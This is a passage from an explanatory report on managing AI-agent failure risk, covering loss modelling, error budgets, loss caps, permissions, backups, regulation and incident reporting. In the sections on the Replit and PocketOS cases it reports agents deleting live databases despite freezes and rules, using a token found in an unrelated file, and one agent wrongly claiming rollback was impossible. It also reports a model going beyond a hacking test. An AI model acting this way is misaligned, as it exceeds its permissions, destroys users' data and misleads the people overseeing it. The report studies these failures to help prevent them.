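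There are also usually options between using a system as it is and banning it. If the hospitals installed each update at 1% of sites first and stopped the rollout if it killed patients, a fault that would have killed 1,000 people might kill about ten, and the system could still save almost as many lives as before.

Attention to catastrophes can also draw effort away from everyday harms. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that a narrow focus on human extinction sidelines engineers fixing today's unreliable systems and may make legislators dismiss AI safety as science fiction. Kasirzadeh still wants policymakers to prepare for unlikely catastrophes, but to put more emphasis on risks that people can already measure and reduce.

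Kasirzadeh's own review with Balint Gyevnar suggests that this had not happened in academic research. Of the 383 papers on AI safety they reviewed, published up to November 2023, only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risks. The review did not measure political attention or funding, where concern about extinction might have had more influence.

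Some work helps with both kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh recommends a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, which could reveal causes that minor and severe failures share. But other work competes for the same money. If a firm counts catastrophes at ten times their expected cost, it should be willing to leave up to $10 of minor losses in place to prevent $1 of expected catastrophic loss.

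## How can one organisation manage both kinds of failure?

A risk matrix cannot compare rare catastrophes with frequent minor failures, so an organisation that faces both needs another way to decide where to spend money. It can model all its losses together, set separate rules for minor and severe failures, or build its systems so that a single failure cannot do much damage.

### One model for all losses

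Banks have long modelled small and large losses together, using a method from insurance called the loss distribution approach. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes the steps. A bank sorts its losses into cells, usually eight business lines by seven types of event. For each cell, it estimates how many losses occur in a year and how their sizes are distributed. A computer then simulates a year by randomly drawing how many losses occur and how large each one is, and adding them up. It typically repeats this at least 100,000 times and ranks the simulated years by total loss.

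Under the international Basel II rules, a bank using this method had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst 0.1% of years. It could subtract the expected loss from this amount if it had already provided for that loss elsewhere. Capital then covered rare, large losses, while the ordinary budget paid for routine ones.

For the firm in the worked example, with a large loss in one task in 10 million, 100,000 simulated years would look roughly like this.

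| Large losses in the year | Number of simulated years | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,480 | $200,000 |
| One | 9,050 | $50.2 million |
| Two | 450 | $100.2 million |
| Three or more | 15 | $150.2 million or more |

The 99.9% figure is the loss in the 100th worst year. Only about 15 years have three or more large losses, so the 100th worst has two and the figure is $100.2 million. Halving the firm's minor errors would reduce it only to $100.1 million. A manager whose only target was this figure would have almost no reason to fix minor errors, although halving them would save $100,000 a year.

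At a rate of one in a billion, about 100 of the 100,000 years would contain a large loss. The 99.9% figure would be about $200,000 if the simulation happened to produce slightly fewer than 100 such years, and about $50 million if it produced slightly more.

Real losses vary in size, but when they are heavy-tailed, an exceptionally bad year usually contains one enormous loss, and the small ones still hardly affect the total. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) describes an approximation based on this fact. A bank with 100 losses a year can estimate its total for a one-in-1,000 year by finding the size of loss that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in a year, or a one in 100,000 chance each time a loss occurs. If the smallest loss is $10,000 and the sizes follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the estimate is about $22 million. Preventing every loss below $20,000 would eliminate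 65% of the bank's losses and 29% of their expected cost, but it would not change the estimate.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

The bank in this example has very little data from which to estimate a one-in-100,000 loss. Basel II normally required at least five years of internal records, which would contain about 500 losses. The largest would typically be about $800,000, so the bank would have to extrapolate to a loss 27 times as large. Even if it knew that losses followed a Pareto distribution exactly, it could estimate α only to within about 0.13 either way, and the 99.9% figure could be anywhere from $12 million to $45 million.

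Banks also had to use other firms' losses and experts' opinions about possible disasters. But Shevchenko points out that industry data typically leave out companies that collapsed, whose losses are the most informative about ruin, and that expert scenarios are very subjective. Shevchenko also cites an analysis of industry data from 2002 in which the losses in some business lines fitted distributions with an infinite average.

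Two banks with similar losses could therefore reach very different capital requirements through equally defensible modelling choices. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing internal models from the rules because the Committee had found that the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks' risk calculations more variable and eroded confidence in their capital ratios.

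The current rules, on the Bank for International Settlements website, use a formula instead. It takes a measure of a bank's business from its financial statements and adjusts it for the bank's average past losses. This makes requirements easier to compare between banks but less sensitive to risk. Income is only loosely related to operational losses, so banks with similar risks can face quite different requirements. A bank that buys better protection against a rare disaster may also get no reduction in its requirement, because the disaster would probably not have appeared in its loss history.

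The Committee withdrew the models only for setting minimum capital. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that banks would instead use them to calculate the extra capital that supervisors consider when they review each bank individually.

A firm that uses AI agents doesn't need figures that regulators can compare across firms, but it has even less data than a bank. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure agents, sets loss sizes by scenario because no systematic history of claims exists. A firm's past losses also become a poor guide to future ones whenever the developer replaces the model. A simulation can still show the firm which assumptions matter most, but its 99.9% figure deserves little trust.

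### An error budget for minor failures

Minor failures happen often enough that a firm can control them by setting a target and keeping a running total. In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping large online services running, teams do this with an error budget, which is the number of failures a service may have in a given period.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives 1 million requests in four weeks and aims to answer 99.9% of them successfully, so its budget is 1,000 errors. The team can keep releasing new versions as long as it stays within the budget. If it exceeds the budget, it must halt all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

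Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the budget is meant to settle a conflict much like the one between adopters and risk managers. Companies largely judge product developers on how quickly they release features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so the developers want fewer checks and the engineers want more. Once both sides have agreed on a budget, the developers have their own reason to slow down when it is nearly used up, and the engineers have little reason to object to releases while plenty remains. But this works only if the engineers have the authority to stop a release.

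Google treats the reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. For a service with $1 million in revenue, raising the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 if every request has equal value. This calculation uses the neutral view from the previous section, which suits failures that each do little harm.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends the error budget to AI agents, so that hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns use it up along with conventional failures. The organisation can let its agents do more without approval while plenty of the budget remains, and it returns more decisions to people as the budget runs down. The proposal seems sensible for minor errors, but the paper's three empirical studies examined past incidents, available tools and company practices, so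 they do not show whether the rule works.

An error budget cannot control severe failures. Suppose the firm in the worked example allows its agent 25,000 errors a year, more than the 20,000 it normally makes. If the budget counts every error equally, losing the customer database uses 0.004% of it. If it weights errors by cost, the same $50 million loss uses 200 years' budget, but only after the database is lost.

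Linking an agent's autonomy to its error budget could increase the risk of severe failures. An agent that makes few minor errors uses little of its budget and so gains wider access, but its severe failures may have different causes from its minor ones.

Google makes an exception for some severe failures. In its example of a contacts app, engineers would work quickly to fix a fault that occasionally stopped profile pictures from loading. But if the app showed one user's private contacts to another, shutting down the whole service during the repair would be appropriate, regardless of how many requests had failed.

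### A cap on severe losses

A firm can combine the neutral treatment of minor failures with a strict limit on severe ones by choosing the safeguards that:

minimise c(x) + E[L(x)], subject to ES(L(x)) ≤ B

Here x is a set of safeguards, c(x) is their annual cost and L(x) is the year's losses with those safeguards in place. E[L(x)] is the expected loss, ES(L(x)) is the expected shortfall, and B is the highest expected shortfall the firm will accept. All failures count towards the cost the firm minimises, but minor ones hardly affect whether the expected shortfall stays within B.

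Expected shortfall works better as a cap than value at risk, because two systems can each stay within their share of a value-at-risk cap and still exceed it together. Suppose a firm has two independent agents, each with a 0.6% chance a year of losing $50 million. At the 99% level, each has a value at risk of zero because 0.6% is less than 1%. Together, they have a 1.2% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $50 million. Their expected shortfalls are $30 million each and about $50 million combined. A firm's expected shortfall can never exceed the sum of its departments' expected shortfalls, so if each department stays within its share of the cap, the firm does too.

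Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose caps of this form for AI agents. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. They would set a separate cap for each type of harm, such as lost money, exposed data and broken regulations, because nobody can say how many dollars an exposed customer record is worth. They would also directly limit the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and the firm could not exceed that limit however much it stood to gain.

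Such a limit has to account for how much work the agent does. In their illustrative example, the limit is a one in 1,000 chance per customer session of an irreversible transfer above $50,000. A firm with a million annual sessions could meet that limit and still have 1,000 such transfers a year.

The greater difficulty is knowing whether a firm meets the cap. Suppose the firm in the worked example caps its expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years at B = $10 million. If one task in 10 million causes a $50 million loss, its expected shortfall is $74 million, because nearly half of those worst years contain two or more large losses. If the rate is one in a billion, its expected shortfall is $5.2 million. The firm meets the cap only at the lower rate, and it would need decades of records to tell which rate is right.

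A firm can avoid this problem by limiting the size of large losses. If safeguards kept every large loss to $5 million, the expected shortfall would be $7.6 million at the higher rate and $700,000 at the lower one. The firm would stay within its cap at either rate.

### Limiting harm by design

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure does harm. They write the expected loss per decision as:

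P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average cost when harm occurs.

In an invented example, a lender's AI system assesses 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures cause harm and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% cause harm and the expected loss is $225,000 a month. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, review saves the lender an expected $950,000 a month after that expense, even though the AI is no more accurate.

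Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software on 1 August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They calculate from the size of the loss that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. This calculation treats a single loss as if it were a long-run average, but the same loss could have come from a process that failed once in 1,000 installations.

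The case for an emergency stop does not depend on that number. If Knight's losses grew at a steady rate, the firm lost nearly $10 million a minute, and a switch that halted trading after five minutes would have limited the total to about $49 million.

Multiplying the three averages can also understate the expected loss, because an attack may worsen all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer service agent that was attacked in 3% of its sessions. During an attack, harmful actions were more likely, the firm was less able to reverse them and each did more damage. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1%. These numbers depend on assumptions that Nagaraj and Lee call illustrative. A firm can avoid the error by calculating the expected loss separately for normal sessions and for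 attacks.

### The databases deleted at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to a blog post by Vanlightly.

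Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the company founder's detailed account of the PocketOS deletion on 24 April 2026. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to the cloud provider, Railway. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database.

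PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy of its data. The next morning, customers arrived at car rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

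Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletions. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and both Cursor and PocketOS had given the PocketOS agent rules against destructive actions. A firm also needs safeguards that don't depend on the agent following instructions.

#### Narrow permissions

An agent without permission to delete live data cannot delete it by mistake. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that the token could also delete storage. Crane blames Railway for giving every such token full powers. Railway replied that it offered narrower tokens, but admitted that its setup process did not make the choice obvious (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

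A firm has to check the permissions it deliberately gives its agent and also remove powerful tokens from any files the agent can read, because the agent may find permissions it wasn't given. After the Replit deletion, the platform separated databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. This makes it harder for a mistake during development to reach live data.

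Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful, and approvals take time. Checking 10,000 risky actions a year for two minutes each would take staff about 330 hours. Staff may also begin to approve actions without reading them, so approval is better reserved for the few actions that could do serious harm. Crane adds that the agent should not be able to complete the confirmation by itself.

#### Reversible actions

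Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions made through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. This delay protects against mistakes that nobody predicted, provided someone notices them in time. It may be unsuitable for data that a firm must legally erase promptly.

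Many harmful actions cannot be undone. A firm cannot make leaked data private again, and may be unable to recover a payment. Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither detection nor reversal can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit, so the firm has to make the action impossible. However, their proof assumes that human review cannot intercept the action. Review can work where a person must approve a payment before it leaves the bank and the agent cannot bypass that step.

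#### Separate backups

A backup protects data only if it survives the event that destroys the original. PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume as its database, so the deletion seemed to have destroyed both. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire.

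At both Replit and PocketOS, data that had seemed lost turned out to be recoverable. Better knowledge of the recovery options could have saved PocketOS much of its three days of disruption. Not relying on the agent would also have helped, since the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback.

#### Staged release

Staged release, which could have limited the CrowdStrike crashes, also works well for agents when an update makes severe failures common. If an update caused a severe failure in one task in 1,000, a trial of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly reveal the problem before the update reached the other 990,000 tasks that year. The trial should use data that the firm can easily restore, or a failure during the trial could be as expensive as the one the trial was meant to prevent.

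If the update caused a severe failure in one task in 10 million, the same trial would have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Staged release therefore gives little protection against the rarest failures, while permissions and backups work equally well no matter how rare a failure is.

### What should the firm in the example buy?

Suppose halving its minor errors would cost the firm $80,000 a year and save it $100,000. The firm can also pay $300,000 a year for separate backups that cut a large loss from $50 million to $5 million. The table shows the total expected cost per year, including the safeguards, and the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years, which covers losses only.

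| Choice | Expected cost, 1 in 10 million | Expected cost, 1 in 1 billion | Expected shortfall, 1 in 10 million | Expected shortfall, 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5.2 million | $250,000 | $74.4 million | $5.2 million |
| Halve minor errors | $5.18 million | $230,000 | $74.3 million | $5.1 million |
| Buy backups | $1 million | $505,000 | $7.6 million | $700,000 |
| Both | $980,000 | $485,000 | $7.5 million | $600,000 |

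Halving the minor errors is worth $20,000 a year however often large losses occur, so the firm can do that without first settling how often they do. The backups save $4.5 million a year if one task in 10 million causes a large loss, but only $45,000 if one in a billion does. They save $45 million each time a large loss occurs, so they pay for themselves if one occurs at least every 150 years, or every 150 million tasks.

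The firm does not know the rate, but it can work out how sure it would have to be that the rate is low before going without the backups. If the rate is either one in 10 million or one in a billion, the backups are worth buying unless the firm is at least 94% sure of the lower rate. A firm that first thought the two equally likely would need about 28 years without a large loss to become that sure.

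#### When the loss would close the firm

The break-even rate is lower for a firm that could not survive the loss. Suppose the business is worth $150 million to its owners but has so little cash that a $50 million loss would close it. The backups would then save the owners $145 million each time, and would be worth buying at any rate above about one in 480 million.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. By the logarithmic measure in the previous section, a firm with $60 million should buy the backups if the rate is above about one in 340 million. If the firm capped the expected shortfall at $10 million, it would have to buy them at any rate above about one in 510 million.

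These firms may knowingly pay more for the backups than they save in direct losses. At one in 300 million, for example, the backups cost $300,000 a year and save an average of $150,000, so the firm pays a net $150,000 a year for protection against ruin. At one in a billion, none of the three arguments would justify buying them.

#### If the backups fail

These figures assume the backups always work. If restoration failed in one case in ten, the backups would still save $4.05 million a year at the higher rate of large losses, so they would look nearly as good an investment. But the expected shortfall would rise from $7.6 million to about $51 million, far above the cap.

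To stay below $10 million at that rate, the firm needs restoration to fail no more than about once in 190 attempts. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 570 trials without a failure. An automated daily test could complete them in 19 months, but it would not reveal a fault that appears only in a real emergency, such as an agent deleting the backups too.

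## How should developers, adopters and users divide the work?

The firm in the worked example can test its own backups, but it cannot retrain the model or see how the same agent behaves for other customers. The developer can do both, but it does not know which of the firm's databases are live or who may delete them. At present, developers and adopters divide the work mainly by severity, with developers' safety frameworks concentrating on mass harm and adopters having to manage the rest.

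### What developers' frameworks cover

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different thresholds. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said when it published this second framework that the first was still the foundation of its approach.

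OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that the company's safeguards also address many harms below the higher threshold, and that setting it high helps the worst risks get enough attention.

Anthropic works under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from AI that automates research, and from chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts critics' complaint that version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless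 the company takes extra precautions.

All three companies therefore choose precautions largely based on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ability is only a stand-in for risk. Two models with the same hacking skill pose different risks if anyone can use one and only vetted companies can use the other. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. OpenAI estimates probabilities for three of its four kinds of risk, but its framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. An adopter cannot use the framework to work out how likely an agent is to cause a severe loss.

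Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

### What adopters' standards cover

Adopters can use two general standards. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified under it. Neither sets a minimum severity, so both cover minor failures, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and serious ones, such as a deleted database. Developers also use them, and OpenAI names both as influences on its own framework.

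The NIST framework and the ISO standard tell an organisation how to organise its work, but their weakness is that they don't specify how safe its system has to be. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the NIST framework asks an organisation to specify a system's purpose, requirements and stakeholders, and the ISO standard asks it to determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. An adopter can do all this conscientiously and still not know whether its agent will delete a database once every ten years or once every thousand.

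Banks face stricter rules about suppliers. US supervisors have long expected banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build, even when the vendor keeps how they work secret. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It makes financial firms responsible for managing the risks from their technology suppliers. It also lets supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly, which matters because a bank may have little influence over a supplier many times its size.

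In practice the roles overlap. Microsoft and Google both build models and sell products that run on them, and many firms adapt a model before they use it. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way for linked companies to list what they depend on or agree who is responsible for each connection. PocketOS lost its database at such a connection when Cursor's agent found a token that PocketOS had created and used it to request a deletion, which Railway's system accepted.

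### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for uses. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

For high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act puts duties on both the supplier and the adopter. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of these uses, including sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans and controlling safety components in transport. Adopters will have to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and tell the supplier about serious incidents.

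Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed them this year, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Position in December 2026 |
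|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU, listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Suppliers and adopters | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | Suppliers and adopters | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
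| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Anyone who chooses to | Voluntary |

For now, the AI-specific law on severe failures therefore applies mostly to developers. Adopters must still obey the Act's bans on certain practices, as well as older laws such as those on data protection.

The EU's high-risk list classifies systems by what they do rather than by how large a loss they could cause. Software that sorts CVs is on the list even at a firm that hires one person a year. A coding agent with access to a car rental company's live database is generally not on the list, even though it could put the company out of business.

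An adopter can also legally become a supplier. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that this happens when a firm sells someone else's system under its own brand, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. The rule settles who is responsible after such a change, but a firm that cannot inspect the model's inner workings may struggle to carry out a supplier's duties.

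#### Which incidents need reporting

The EU defines a serious incident by the kind of harm it causes. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and there is no minimum financial loss. Developers of models with systemic risk already have to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. The equivalent duty for high-risk systems will probably have little practical effect until the rules that classify those systems apply.

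California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and some smaller events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The law places no such duty on adopters. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train an equally capable model could fall outside it.

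SB 53 may not last in its present form. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in 2026, would have overridden much state law.

### Where three losses fall

The table compares these thresholds with losses of $100,000, $50 million and $2 billion, each from a single incident in which nobody is hurt.

| | $100,000 | $50 million | $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and ISO standards, if the adopter follows them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
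| EU definition of a serious incident | Depends on the kind of harm | Depends on the kind of harm | Depends on the kind of harm |
| California's definition of catastrophic risk | Too small | Too small | Large enough, if the cause qualifies |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Too small | Too small | Large enough, if the kind of risk qualifies |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too small | Too small | Too small |

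An adopter can usually manage a $100,000 loss with its own budget and procedures. The $50 million loss is harder to manage because it could put the adopter out of business, yet it is far below California's threshold and both of OpenAI's. Knight Capital's $440 million loss would also have been below all three thresholds.

A larger loss can also fall outside California's definition, which depends on the cause of the loss as well as its size. An AI trading system that lost $2 billion by misreading an instruction would probably not count, since it would not have helped with a weapon, escaped anyone's control or done anything resembling a crime. A faulty update that stopped thousands of firms from working for a day would probably not count either, even if it cost as much as CrowdStrike's.

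Developers still have commercial reasons to prevent such losses. A customer that loses its database may leave and tell others, and Railway extended its 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion without a law requiring it. But a developer's safety team has no threshold to apply to these failures, and an adopter that reads the developer's framework may wrongly assume that somebody has assessed them.

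### Who should prevent which failures?

It would be better to divide the work by safeguard, and to give each safeguard to whoever can provide it most easily. Dividing it by severity makes little sense when the same mistake can be trivial or ruinous depending on what the agent has access to.

Suppose 1,000 adopters use the same coding agent and all want it to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. If the developer can add this for $1 million, while each adopter would have to spend $20,000, the developer should do it, because the adopters would spend $20 million in total. But adopters should set permissions themselves if each can restrict its own agent for $1,000 and the developer would have to spend $10,000 studying each adopter's systems, because this saves $9 million in total.

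The party that can provide a safeguard most cheaply may not want to pay for it. In this example, the developer bears the whole $1 million cost, while the adopters get most of the benefit. Adopters could cover the cost by each paying $1,000 more, but only if they know the safeguard exists and value it.

Those who can see a failure can't always prevent it. A developer can notice rare failures across its many customers, but it may see only a command to delete a volume, without knowing that the volume held live data. The adopter knows what harm the failure did, and the user is often the first to know that an answer is wrong.

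The division of work can also take into account who can bear the loss. A developer with billions in revenue could pay $50 million and stay in business, but many of its customers could not. If the developer always paid, though, adopters would have less reason to restrict permissions and test their backups. Ability to pay doesn't help settle the division for mass harm, because no company can compensate for the deaths of thousands of people.

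In the PocketOS case, these considerations pointed to different parties. Railway could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply, by extending its existing delay on deletions. PocketOS and its customers could see the damage first. Anthropic could perhaps have borne the loss most easily, but it controlled neither the token nor the backups. The party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should be responsible for doing so, because prevention reduces the harm. Ability to pay matters for dividing any remaining loss, which is a question for insurance and liability law.

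Severe failures justify an exception, because a single safeguard may not be enough. If an agent attempts ten ruinous deletions a year and the developer's confirmation step stops nine of them, one gets through each year. If the adopter's own approval step independently stops 90% of the rest, the rate falls to one a decade. An adopter that dropped its check because the developer already had one would make these deletions ten times as frequent.

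| | Developer | Adopter | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing errors | Train and test the model | Test it on the firm's own tasks | Check answers within their expertise |
| Limiting damage | Safe default settings, confirmation steps | Permissions, approvals, separate backups | |
| Noticing failures | Look for patterns across customers | Record failures and near misses | Report wrong answers |
| Preventing mass harm | Assess dangerous abilities before release | Keep the developer's safeguards switched on | |

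Users have the fewest responsibilities because they often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A patient may miss an implausible dose that a doctor might notice. The Air Canada passenger had no easy way to know that the airline's chatbot had misstated its refund policy. Employees can reasonably do more checking than customers if their employer gives them time.

### Reports from users and adopters to developers

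OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists user feedback, such as support tickets, among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, its own employees, regulators and the press. A support ticket that only describes a deleted file is of limited use, because the developer also needs to know the model version, the agent's permissions, which safeguard stopped the failure, and how many tasks the adopter ran.

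Even patchy reporting can be useful when many adopters take part. If 1,000 firms each have 200 near misses a year and report 5% of them, the developer will receive about 27 reports a day. An update that doubled the rate of near misses would raise this to about 55, which the developer could notice within a day. A single firm that recorded all its own near misses would need about two weeks to be reasonably sure that the rate had changed.

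The number of tasks is essential because reports also rise when more people use a product or when a news story encourages them to complain.

A report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows how useful such totals can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate applies to hacking tests without safeguards, not to ordinary use, but it gave the developer a far clearer idea of the problem than nine anecdotes would have. Anthropic published its own investigation eleven weeks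 after the institute's report.

### What adopters need from developers

The event tree for the data-management agent shows why neither the developer nor the adopter can estimate the risk alone. The developer can measure how often the agent misreads a task, but only the adopter can find out how often its own permissions, approvals and backups would fail to prevent a permanent loss.

In that example, the firm expected one permanent loss a century. If a new version of the model misread ten times as many tasks, the firm should expect one every decade. Unless the developer announced the change, the firm would keep planning for the lower rate. Adopters therefore need notice before a model changes, the new version's test results, and access to the old version until they have had time to repeat their own tests.

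They also need to know about other customers' severe failures. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, for example, could prompt other firms to look for powerful tokens in files their agents can read. A warning from the developer could reach every customer at once, including those who never read an incident database.

Developers already publish some of this information in system cards, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the industry's use of such documents as uneven. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their models' abilities and limits to companies that build products on them. A firm that only buys a finished product may never see that description. The Act also includes a duty to give instructions to adopters of high-risk systems, but that is one of the duties lawmakers postponed.

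A developer can only tell adopters about the problems it knows of. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, points out a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons and went unnoticed for eleven months. An adopter that relied on the filters during that time could not have discovered the gap.

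### Secrecy and outside checks

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers, and test results can reveal methods to competitors. A partial solution is to have an outside reviewer examine the confidential material and publish a verdict.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the company's case that the risk from misaligned models was low. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed with the conclusion.

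This check was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not look for evidence that it had left out. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers would be more confident in the review if the company had never had a veto.

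METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had access to extensive non-public data when it reviewed the August report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

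Wider access did not mean the public learned much more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

Preparing for an outside check can be useful in itself. Anthropic found the last of its four cybersecurity incidents in transcripts it came across while assembling material for METR.

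Outside reviewers have also begun to examine several developers together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But all these reviews deal with catastrophic or "rogue" behaviour. An adopter worried about a $50 million mistake would need someone to check different claims, such as how often an agent ignores an instruction not to delete data.

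### Liability and cost

A firm that reports a near miss creates a record that a customer or regulator might use against it, and a developer that warns of a severe failure admits that it knew of the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise both to say as little as possible.

US aviation reduced this problem by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish mistakes. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It can also waive penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI version would need similar exceptions, or a company could report its worst failures to protect itself from penalties.

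SB 53 contains a weaker form of this protection. It keeps incident reports out of public records and requires the state to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Adopters could learn something from those summaries, but only about incidents serious enough to meet the law's definition.

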